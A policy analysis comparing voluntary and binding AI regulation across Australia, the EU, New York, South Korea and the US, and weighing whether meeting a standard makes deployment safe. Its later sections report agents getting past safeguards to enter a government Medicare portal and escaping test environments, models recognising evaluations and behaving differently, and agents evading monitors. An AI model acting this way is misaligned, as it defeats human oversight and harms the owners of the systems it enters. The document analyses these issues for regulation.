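The size of each gap depends on which practice Fifth Quadrant chose for the comparison. For human control it chose a demanding practice, but the full report also lists a simpler one, which 37% had: a mechanism that lets people intervene in critical AI decisions. Using that figure would shrink the gap from 35 points to 21. That is still large, and there are gaps in every area, so overconfidence is probably common even if its size is uncertain.

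Only 21% had checked a vendor's performance claims when planning to use a model whose workings they could not see. This was the lowest figure for any practice in the survey, and probably the most worrying, since most deployers buy their AI.

All of these figures are self-reported. Nobody inspected test reports or risk registers, and the respondents were often the people responsible for the work. They might have exaggerated or not known what other departments had done. The survey also excludes businesses with fewer than 20 staff, which are most Australian businesses.

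Nearly 250 organisations also assessed themselves using an online version of the index, and they averaged 44. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* treats the near-identical averages as a sign that 44 is a fair national figure. But the two samples differed widely on other measures. In the self-assessments, 53% had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, compared with 28% in the survey, and the bottom group made up 31% of one sample and 17% of the other. Organisations that seek out a self-assessment tool are unlikely to be typical, and two unrepresentative samples can produce the same average by coincidence.

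The survey can't show that the voluntary standard changed anyone's behaviour. Of the top-scoring organisations with standards, 84% reported greater efficiency and lower risk as a result, compared with 26% in the bottom group. In its summary, Fifth Quadrant took results like these as "demonstrating standard's effectiveness". But the top group also included more large companies and had more experience with AI, either of which could explain the difference. To measure the standard's effect, researchers would need to follow organisations before and after they adopted it and compare them with similar organisations that did not.

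### What certification did for older standards

Researchers have studied companies that adopted older management-system standards, which resemble ISO/IEC 42001 in structure. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to stay in business, and their sales, workforce and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

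These results suggest that management systems can be good for a business. They give less reason to expect benefits for people the standard was not written to protect, since workplace safety barely changed under ISO 9001, which is a quality standard. The comparison is also limited because the researchers could match companies on size, industry and past performance, but not on whether a company had just hired a capable manager who would have improved it anyway.

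A closer parallel for AI safety is OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for workplace safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records with official injury data for American workplaces and found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certified workplaces then reduced their injuries further, by about a fifth.

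Those two findings matter for different decisions. Suppose uncertified factories have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers and certified factories have 3, down from 3.75 before certification. The standard accounts for a reduction of 0.75, and the other 1.25 of the gap already existed. A customer choosing between factories can use the whole gap, because the certificate identifies safer workplaces. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory can count on only the 0.75, and perhaps less, because companies forced to certify may put in less effort than volunteers did.

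In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied how thoroughly certified facilities implemented the environmental standard ISO 14001. Some used the standard in their daily work, while others did little more than was needed to pass the audit. Facilities that implemented it well improved their environmental performance more than the others. Both held the same certificate, so an outsider could not tell them apart.

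These studies relied on existing records of outcomes such as injuries and bankruptcies, and AI has no equivalent records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. ISO/IEC 42001 has also been available only since December 2023. Researchers would therefore have great difficulty detecting any fall in discrimination by certified AI companies.

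### Smart devices: from a voluntary code to binding rules

Australia has already replaced one voluntary technology code with law. On 3 September 2020 it released a code for internet-connected household devices such as baby monitors, televisions and security cameras (Department of Home Affairs' *Lifting the cyber security of the internet of things* (2020)). Many of these devices had poor security. The government recommended the measures in the Department of Home Affairs' *Code of Practice* as a minimum standard, but manufacturers could ignore them. The consumer group ACCAN had supported a code but argued that it should be enforceable.

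An official evaluation in March 2021 suggested that the voluntary, principles-based guidance had a "limited impact on business decision-making", according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory security standards and industry-led voluntary cyber security labelling scheme* (2025). Makers of cheap devices were the least likely to improve their security. The evaluation came only six months after the code, which is little time to redesign a product, so it may have underestimated the code's eventual effect.

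But the problem seemed likely to last. Manufacturers and consumer advocates told the government that companies had too little incentive to build secure products. A careful manufacturer spends more and takes longer to get its camera into shops. Buyers notice the higher price but usually can't judge the security, so the careless manufacturer wins the sale. A voluntary code doesn't solve this, because the companies that follow it bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

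The mandatory rules took effect on 4 March 2026, under the Cyber Security Act 2024 (MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*). They are much narrower than the code they replaced, which had 13 principles. The rules follow the first three principles of a European standard, ETSI EN 303 645. These cover passwords, the reporting of security flaws and software updates.

The rules are narrower but more precise. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one, and factory passwords must not follow a predictable pattern, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Rules 2025 for Smart Devices were adopted*. The manufacturer must also provide a statement of compliance that includes how long it will support the product. An inspector could buy ten cameras and quickly check whether the passwords were all the same. An inspector checking whether a company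 had "appropriate" AI testing, by comparison, would first have to decide what was appropriate.

Some respondents to the government's consultation wanted six principles or the whole European standard. The Department of Home Affairs chose three because Australia is a small market, and manufacturers might stop selling there if it demanded more than other countries. To reduce compliance costs further, the department gave the industry a year to prepare and planned to recognise comparable foreign standards. Strict national rules could also drive away AI developers, and a country would find it harder to do without a leading AI model than without one brand of security camera.

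The government could also apply the rules to products that put more than household privacy at risk. The department decided to include rooftop solar inverters and home batteries because a hacker who controlled enough of them might disrupt the electricity grid. Phones, computers and cars are exempt.

The rules are too new to have a record, so their expected benefit comes from a model. British analysts estimated that the three principles would reduce the probability of attacks on smart devices by 20% to 70%, assuming that manufacturers comply. That range runs from a modest improvement to a great success.

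Whether they comply will depend partly on the regulator, an office within the Department of Home Affairs. It describes its approach as "uplift-focused", meaning it prefers to help companies improve. This is reasonable in the first year, but the Act also lets the department order a company to fix a product, stop selling it or recall it. If the department never uses these powers, makers of cheap devices will have much the same incentives as they had under the code.

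Binding rules came five and a half years after the voluntary code. The security of a camera password changed little in that time, but AI went from models that could write a passable paragraph to agents that break into government websites. A similar delay in AI regulation would therefore do far more harm.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Binding rules can also have very little uptake. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city enacted it in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants it uses the tool. The audit compares how often people of different races and sexes are selected or score well.

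The law sets no minimum selection ratio. The hiring tool from the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.70, could stay in use as long as the employer published that figure, although the employer might still lose a case under other discrimination laws. Publishing the figures was meant to reduce bias by leading applicants to avoid biased employers and employers to demand fairer software.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, tested whether the information was reaching applicants. Over about two weeks in October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had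 published an audit.

The 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives that score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's decision. If the score counts for 40% of the decision and an interview counts for 60%, the law does not apply, though it could apply to another employer using the same software. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

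Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. This change may only mean that a biased tool now rejects people in other cities instead.

The students looked only at employers that hired Cornell graduates or ranked highly for internships, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. They also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent privately to applicants. But trained students with half an hour to search could rarely find an audit, and ordinary applicants would probably find one even less often.

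The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios were below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below it. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These findings don't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but those with bad results had a financial reason to hide them. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is US$1,500 a day, or US$547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could be evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

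Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

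*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one test caller to the complaints hotline was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Because the hotline handled complaints this way, the low number of complaints is poor evidence of how many applicants had grounds for one.

The state auditors' figures also have limits, because they include potential problems that the city had not confirmed as violations. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably more careful than average, and the comparison did not cover employers that had published none.

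The city department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed its limited enforcement on a lack of resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. *Null Compliance* had described the department as having no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors thought it had that power and rarely used it.

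The department has since become more active. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but this advice is plausible. If more audits now appear, inspection will be the cause, since the text of the law will be the same.

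### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, allows a comparison within a single law. It covers both high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, and general-purpose models. The duties for each are equally binding but have progressed at very different speeds.

The high-risk duties depend on harmonised standards, and a company that follows these standards is presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish them by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and companies faced legal duties with no agreed way to meet them. The EU then postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

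The missing standards were one of several reasons for seeking a delay. Businesses had lobbied against the cost of the Act, and European governments worried about falling behind the United States and China. But the lack of standards gave supporters of a delay a good argument, because it is hard to justify fining a company for failing to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet.

For general-purpose models, the EU used a faster method. Independent experts, working with companies and other groups, wrote the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published it in July, about two months late and a month before the legal duties began. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the large American developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and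 security.

The number of signatories measures uptake of the code rather than behaviour, and several had published safety frameworks before the code existed. But some of its requirements are specific enough to check. For example, the code gives developers five days to send a first report after learning of a serious cyber security breach involving their model. Australia had no such deadline when OpenAI took weeks to report that its agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal.

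For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

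The Commission appears ready to use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The outcome is uncertain, partly because some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). Australia's proposed duties would avoid that argument if they clearly applied at all stages of development.

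It is too early to tell whether the Act has made any model safer. The incidents happened while its duties were already in force, so the duties did not prevent them. But to investigate what went wrong, the Commission can require an unwilling company to provide documents, whereas a government that relies on voluntary guidance can only request them.

### South Korea's first year

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, about 13 months after parliament passed it. Like the European law, it covers much of the economy. Companies must label some AI-generated content and tell users when they are dealing with certain AI systems. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and loans, must manage its risks and arrange human oversight.

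The government paired these duties with a promise not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (roughly A$30,000), which a large developer would hardly notice, though a start-up might. The grace period was meant to give companies time to prepare, because many were not ready. In a survey by the industry group Startup Alliance shortly before the law took effect, only about 2% of Korean AI start-ups had a plan for complying.

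That survey came from a group representing companies that would bear the cost, and "a plan for complying" is a vague measure. But like the Australian index, it suggests that many companies that use or build AI have not yet turned general principles into working procedures.

The Act also imposes safety duties on the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. When the law took effect, Korean officials acknowledged that no existing model met all the conditions for these duties. Any developer can work out whether a model exceeds a threshold like this, but it can be set so high that the duties apply to nobody.

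Korea's first year is therefore weak evidence on binding law. It can show how companies respond to a new legal duty when they know nobody will fine them, but without fines the Act is more like guidance. Useful evidence on penalties can't come before 2027.

### The American accord

The United States has instead used a voluntary agreement with deadlines. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

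The accord moved much faster than any law in this comparison. It went from signature to its first deadline in about three months, while Australia has yet to publish a draft bill for the duties it announced in November. The accord's uptake also looks good, because its signatories include Meta, which refused to sign the European code.

Its commitments, such as hiring an auditor by the end of the year, are also easier to check than those in most voluntary documents. But the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work a month before they know what to audit against. Without those standards, they can report what a company does but have no agreed basis for calling it inadequate.

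The accord is legally voluntary, but a request from a president carries more pressure than a guide from an industry department. The companies also want things from the government, including contracts and favourable rules. They may have signed partly for these reasons, which suggests the arrangement is fragile. This president or a later one could lose interest, and no court could then hold the companies to their promises. None of the deadlines has passed yet, so there is no evidence on what the companies will do.

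### What legal force adds

As of early December 2026, the record looks like this:

| Regime | Uptake | Change in behaviour | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's voluntary AI guidance | 33% of surveyed organisations reported having the 2024 standard in place | Unknown; confidence runs ahead of practice | Available on the day of publication | Little for a firm that stops at a written policy |
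| Older certified standards | Better performers were more likely to join the safety standard | About a fifth fewer injuries under that standard; results under ISO 14001 varied with effort | Years before researchers could measure results | Audit fees and staff time |
| Australia's smart-device rules | Limited under the code; now compulsory | Little under the code; no results yet for the rules | Five and a half years from code to binding rules | Kept down by using only three principles |
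| New York City's hiring law | 18 of 391 employers had published an audit | Some new audits; effect on discrimination unknown | Over a year and a half from enactment to enforcement | Audit fees, and the risk of lawsuits after publication |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Most large American developers signed the code | Unclear; investigations reportedly planned | One year to duties, two to fines | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
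| EU duties for high-risk systems | None required yet | Too early to measure | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Preparation without final standards |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Compulsory, but many start-ups were unprepared | Too early to measure | 13 months to duties; at least a year more to fines | Fines of up to about A$30,000 |
| US accord | Six large companies | First deadline is 31 December | Three months | A safety team and an auditor for each company |

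The table shows no clear divide between the results of voluntary and binding regimes. Very few employers visibly complied with New York's binding law, while the voluntary American accord may produce results within weeks. No government has changed one feature of a regime while keeping the rest the same, so attributing results to any one feature is partly a matter of judgement.

Legal force seems to matter most for companies that would not otherwise take part. The smart-device code had the least effect on makers of cheap devices, who had the most to fix, and better guidance would not have removed their reason for ignoring it. The Centre for Future Work's *Five work-related commitments the PM should include in his mandatory AI standards* makes a similar argument about employers, based on incentives rather than measurements. Legal force also allows a regulator to demand evidence and stop a product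 from being sold, which a voluntary standard cannot do however carefully it is drafted.

The clarity of the rules explains much of what happened next. Under the same EU Act, the duties for general-purpose models had a usable code and started on time, while those for high-risk systems had no finished standards and were delayed. In New York, employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, and nearly all of those who replied to the researchers had decided it did not. A rule against shared factory passwords gives manufacturers much less room to do this. Clear rules would improve a voluntary scheme too, because customers could check a supplier's claim to follow them.

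Weak inspection probably explains more of New York's poor record than the size of the fines. Suppose a breach costs an employer $150,000 when the city discovers it. If the city discovers one breach in 17, roughly the ratio between its findings and the state auditors', the average cost of a breach is about $8,800. If it discovered one in two, the average would be $75,000 with the same fine. The certification studies also suggest that inspection matters. Outsiders could learn little from a certificate about which ISO 14001 facilities had done the work, and a more thorough audit might have shown them.

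Penalties still matter, because an inspector who finds a problem needs some way to get it fixed. They also have to exceed what a company saves by breaking the rule. New York's fines are too small for an employer with a biased tool, since publishing the audit may cost more than hiding it. Korea's are too small for any large developer. One remedy is to raise the fines. Another is to protect companies that promptly disclose and correct a problem, so that they are not worse off than those that say nothing.

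This suggests that Australia's planned law will do the most good where companies have little reason to act on their own, and that enforcing it will be harder than passing it. A short list of requirements that inspectors can check, with enough inspectors to check them, would probably change more behaviour than a comprehensive Act without checkable requirements or enough inspectors.

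## Whether meeting a standard makes deployment safe

A good inspector can establish that a company met a standard. It takes a further argument to conclude that the company's AI is safe to deploy, and that argument has five premises:

1. People can name the important harms in advance.
2. Somebody can write requirements that would prevent those harms.
3. Tests before release predict how the system will behave in use.
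4. The requirements stay up to date.
5. The organisations that could cause the harm are within the enforcer's reach.

"Safe" here means that the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Some risk always remains, as it does with a certified kettle, which can still scald someone. The argument depends on all five premises. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all five held would be about 59%. Premises can also hold partly, so a standard that doesn't make a system safe may still make it safer.

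### Naming the harms in advance

A tool that marks possible tumours on chest scans can miss a tumour, or mark a healthy lung and cause a needless biopsy. It may make either mistake more often for some groups of patients or on scans from an unfamiliar machine, and a busy radiologist may rely on it too much. A few doctors and engineers could list most of these risks in an afternoon. They might not foresee a hospital using the tool on children, but a standard can limit the uses it covers.

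Nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose agent, because its customers decide what to use it for and it can do most things a person can do with a browser and keyboard.

Officials foresaw some of the trouble 21 months before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. The 2024 proposals paper discussed loss of control and accidents involving agents, according to *Mandatory Guardrails*, an advocacy group's page about the paper. But "accidents involving agents" is too broad for an engineer to test. Officials would have needed remarkable luck to predict that an agent looking up spending on skin medicines would get into non-public government files.

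The list of harms also keeps growing. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, named misinformation, deceptive deepfakes, anti-democratic propaganda and unsafe health apps among the risks that still needed government attention after the July announcement. Propaganda is especially hard to address with a standard because the harm depends on how an audience reacts, which the developer can't measure before release.

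One solution is for a standard to prohibit an outcome, however it comes about. For example, a standard could forbid agents to enter any computer system without the owner's permission, whatever the task, which would cover every method of breaking in. This works well for harms that people already recognise. But it makes the next two premises harder to satisfy, because somebody has to prevent, and test for, an outcome that can come about in countless ways.

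### Writing requirements that would prevent the harms

Some requirements prevent a whole class of harm. If every security camera has its own password, an attacker can't use one leaked factory password to access them all. A standard for the scan reader could require it to find at least 95% of tumours above a given size when tested on scans from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. An equally simple rule for agents in training is to disconnect them from the internet, so they can't enter a government portal.

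That rule would also have made the agent's task impossible, since the task was to research public spending online. Developers want agents that can use real websites because customers will want them. OpenAI could probably have met a softer requirement to "have safeguards", and the incident would still have happened. According to EconoTimes, the agent got past website blocks on its way to the files, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that it bypassed safeguards during training.

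A better requirement would lie between these two. The developer could send every request from the agent through a separate gateway that the agent can't alter and that allows only approved sites. The standard would specify what the gateway has to block, and an evaluator would test it by having a capable model try to get past it. This would probably have stopped the Medicare intrusion. It would also make the agent less useful, because it sometimes couldn't reach a page it needs, and companies will press for longer lists of approved sites. A requirement to manage risks well, like those behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, wouldn't restrict the agent in this way, but it would leave the company to decide what the gateway blocks.

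### Tests before release and behaviour in use

Tests of the scan reader are fairly easy to trust. A hospital can run it on scans from past patients whose diagnoses are now known. Next year's patients will mostly resemble those patients, and the scan reader processes a scan the same way whether or not it is being tested.

A general-purpose model may not be so consistent. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's ability to pick up cues that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it picks up those cues, its test results will overstate how well it behaves once deployed. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

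For several years, researchers have been finding signs that language models can tell when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, without prompting, produced reasoning about being in a test. It also cites a finding that a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could recognise tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and could often identify what a test was for.

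*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same ability inside six models. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. In every model, the probe scored above 0.7 at the layer where it worked best. This means that, given one prompt of each kind, it would identify the evaluation prompt more than seven times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing.

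This shows that the models carry some information about whether they are in a test, but not that they act on it. The probe may also partly be detecting a difference in style between the two sets of prompts. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's own tests, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026).

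Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Its measured failure rate will be about 1 in 10,000, so it will pass a standard that allows 1 in 5,000. Showing that a failure is rare already takes a very large sample, but running more trials won't correct this error, because larger samples reduce only random error and this one comes from the agent behaving differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, and treat a result with suspicion if a probe suggests that the agent recognised the test. Neither method is reliable enough yet to certify an agent.

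The best reply is that a standard need not rely on tests before release. The developer can monitor real use, where there is no test to recognise, and report what goes wrong. If the same agent attempts a million tasks, it will fail about 1,000 times. A monitor that catches one failure in twenty will still give investigators 50 cases. Regulators also monitor medicines after release, because some side effects are too rare to appear in a trial.

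Monitoring also has weaknesses. Researchers at METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that agents can hide work on a secondary task from a monitor, though they were easier to catch when the hidden task was harder. OpenAI reported in a system card that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Even good monitoring detects a harm only after it has begun. This is tolerable if the harm is small and reversible, such as a batch of wrong refunds, but much less so if an agent has helped somebody attack a power grid. Monitoring also has to start in training, because the agent in the Medicare incident was an unreleased model.

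Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox that the government checked only once a day. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI has since described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents. These measures are voluntary in Australia for now, so OpenAI could drop them without breaking an Australian standard.

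### Keeping the requirements up to date

ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication. METR measures AI progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

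At that rate it would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, in the three years a committee takes to write one standard. It would grow by about half just in the nine weeks that Standards Australia allows for public comment. The trend may not continue for three years, but a committee starting today can't safely assume that it will stop.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the November rate, that shift equals about four months of progress, so it makes little difference to a three-year process.

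Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, well past the easier range, so this difference affects comparisons with old models more than it affects the recent trend.

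Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Using internal company data, Naam calculated that horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

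If Naam is right, a standards committee has more time than METR's trend suggests, but probably still not the three years ISO takes to write a standard. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time over METR's whole record at about 197 days, far longer than the November figure. Even at that rate, the horizon would grow almost fiftyfold in three years.

The tests also become outdated. In January, METR reported that the latest models could already do most of the tasks in its updated set, and by November it was using new and harder ones. If a law had fixed the January tasks as its measure of dangerous ability, those tasks would have been of little use to assessors by the end of the year.

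None of this matters much for models that read medical scans. The models will improve, but tumours will look the same in 2029 as they do in 2026, so a requirement to find 95% of them will still make sense.

For systems that change quickly, standards bodies and governments can use documents that are faster to produce, but each kind has a drawback. A *technical specification*, for example, is an ISO document for subjects where methods are still developing. The responsible committee can approve it without the vote of ISO's whole membership that a full standard requires. This saves time, but regulators have less reason to treat the document as settled international practice.

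A code of practice can be quicker still. Experts began drafting the EU's code for general-purpose models in autumn 2024 and finished in about ten months. At METR's current rate, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold in that time, which is still uncomfortable but far less than a thousandfold. However, a code may not cover every company, because companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did. Companies covered by the EU's code also took part in the drafting, which gave them a chance to weaken it.

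Outcome-based duties require a company to prevent a type of harm but let it choose how. The government's planned digital duty of care is an example. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, thinks it could be a bright spot because it would be general, flexible and suited to many kinds of AI. The proposed failure-to-prevent offence would work similarly. Such duties don't go out of date when a new model appears, because a court can consider what was reasonable at the time.

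In exchange, companies lose certainty. They can't hire an assessor to confirm in advance that they have taken "reasonable steps". They also have no foreign cases to learn from, because no other country has legislated liability on these terms, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. A duty to prevent *foreseeable* harm also depends on the first premise. After June 2026, a developer could hardly argue that an agent breaking into a website was unforeseeable, but a developer whose model did something entirely new might have a good defence.

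Flexible duties can also take a long time to become law. Fraser notes that the digital duty of care, which the government committed to in late 2024, was still not law in July 2026. The best combination is probably an outcome-based duty in the Act and a code that the regulator revises every few months. Complying with the code would count as evidence of reasonable steps, but not as proof. This approach needs a permanent staff of experts, but by Fraser's account, the government spent 15 months and $200,000 convening an AI expert body, then scrapped it in February 2026.

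### Models trained abroad, open-weight models and internal models

Australia's main leverage over models trained overseas is access to its market. Xinhua reported that the November duties would apply to every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* found a clear signal in Albanese's July speech that access would come with conditions. Some companies also have assets in Australia to lose. OpenAI, for example, is involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney.

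Australia can't use market access to enforce a standard on a company that sells nothing there, even though the company's AI agents can still reach Australian websites. Australian computer-crime law already covers intrusions from abroad that take effect in Australia, but a court can convict only a defendant who had the necessary intention, and can punish that defendant only if they or their property are within its reach. A frontier AI company might also leave Australia if it decides that meeting a strict standard would cost more than the market is worth.

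Other governments can help because they have power over the developers in their territory. In a guide for METR, Kodama, Chen and Xu (2026) cover the frontier AI rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. If those rules are good, Australians benefit without Australia having to enforce them, but Australia has no vote on what they require.

*Open-weight* models are harder to control because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it privately. None of the six duties mentions open-weight models. Australia could require a developer that operates in the country to test a model before publishing it. It could also put duties on websites that distribute models, as the eSafety Commissioner already does for some kinds of harmful material, and on Australian businesses that deploy them.

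Australia can do much less about an open-weight model once the developer has published it. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. Monitoring is the best way to make up for the weakness of tests before release, so without it a standard would have to rely almost entirely on those tests, which may not be reliable. That is a reason to test open-weight models more strictly than models the developer runs on its own computers. The arguments against this are that strict testing would burden researchers and small firms that depend on open models, and that a foreign developer with no Australian business could ignore the requirement.

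Outsiders may not know about models that a company uses only internally. The planned duties would cover development as well as deployment, so in principle they would apply to these models. But to enforce them, an Australian regulator would have to find out what a company is running on its computers in another country.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how open a willing company will be to outside assessment. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which required the same kind of access as checking compliance with a standard would. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers.

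That reason is plausible, and the arrangement did let METR disclose that evidence had been redacted. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the main evidence for them. An Australian law could give the AI Safety Institute the full evidence and require it to keep the details secret, as bank supervisors do. Full access would still leave some questions open, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

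### A bank's credit model and a frontier agent

The argument leads to quite different conclusions for a bank's model that scores loan applicants and for an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Australians already have reason to care about both systems.

| Premise | Bank's credit model | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harms named in advance | Mostly: unfair refusals, loans people can't repay, misuse of personal data | Some outcomes, but not most of the routes to them |
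| Requirements that would prevent them | Yes, once somebody sets the thresholds | Some, at a cost in usefulness |
| Tests predict behaviour | Fairly well, with regular rechecks | Doubtful if the model recognises tests |
| Requirements stay up to date | A yearly review is probably enough | Tests can go out of date within months |
| Organisation within reach | Yes, because APRA supervises the bank | Only if the developer has business in Australia or its own government acts |

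The biggest difference between them is in the tests. A conventional credit model calculates a score from a fixed set of facts, so it gives an applicant the same score in a test as it would on a real application. The bank also learns quickly from use. Suppose in one quarter it gets 5,000 applicants from each of two groups and approves 60% of one and 54% of the other. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.87 to 0.93. The bank can compare that with a threshold of 0.8 every quarter and be confident of the result.

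Like the small lender, the bank has incomplete and ageing repayment data, but the harms are still familiar, measurable and mostly correctable, since a bank that finds a fault can reopen the affected files. If a credit model met well-chosen thresholds and the bank kept checking it, most people could reasonably call it safe to deploy. That judgement would be harder to support if the bank switched to a general-purpose model that read applicants' bank statements and wrote its own recommendations, because the model might respond to details nobody had thought to test.

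If all six proposed duties had been in force on 18 June 2026, OpenAI would have needed security controls, but the agent got past the blocks it met. OpenAI would also have had to manage serious risks, probably including intrusion by an agent. A duty to allow independent evaluation might not yet have applied to an experimental model in training, and a published safety framework would not have stopped anything by itself.

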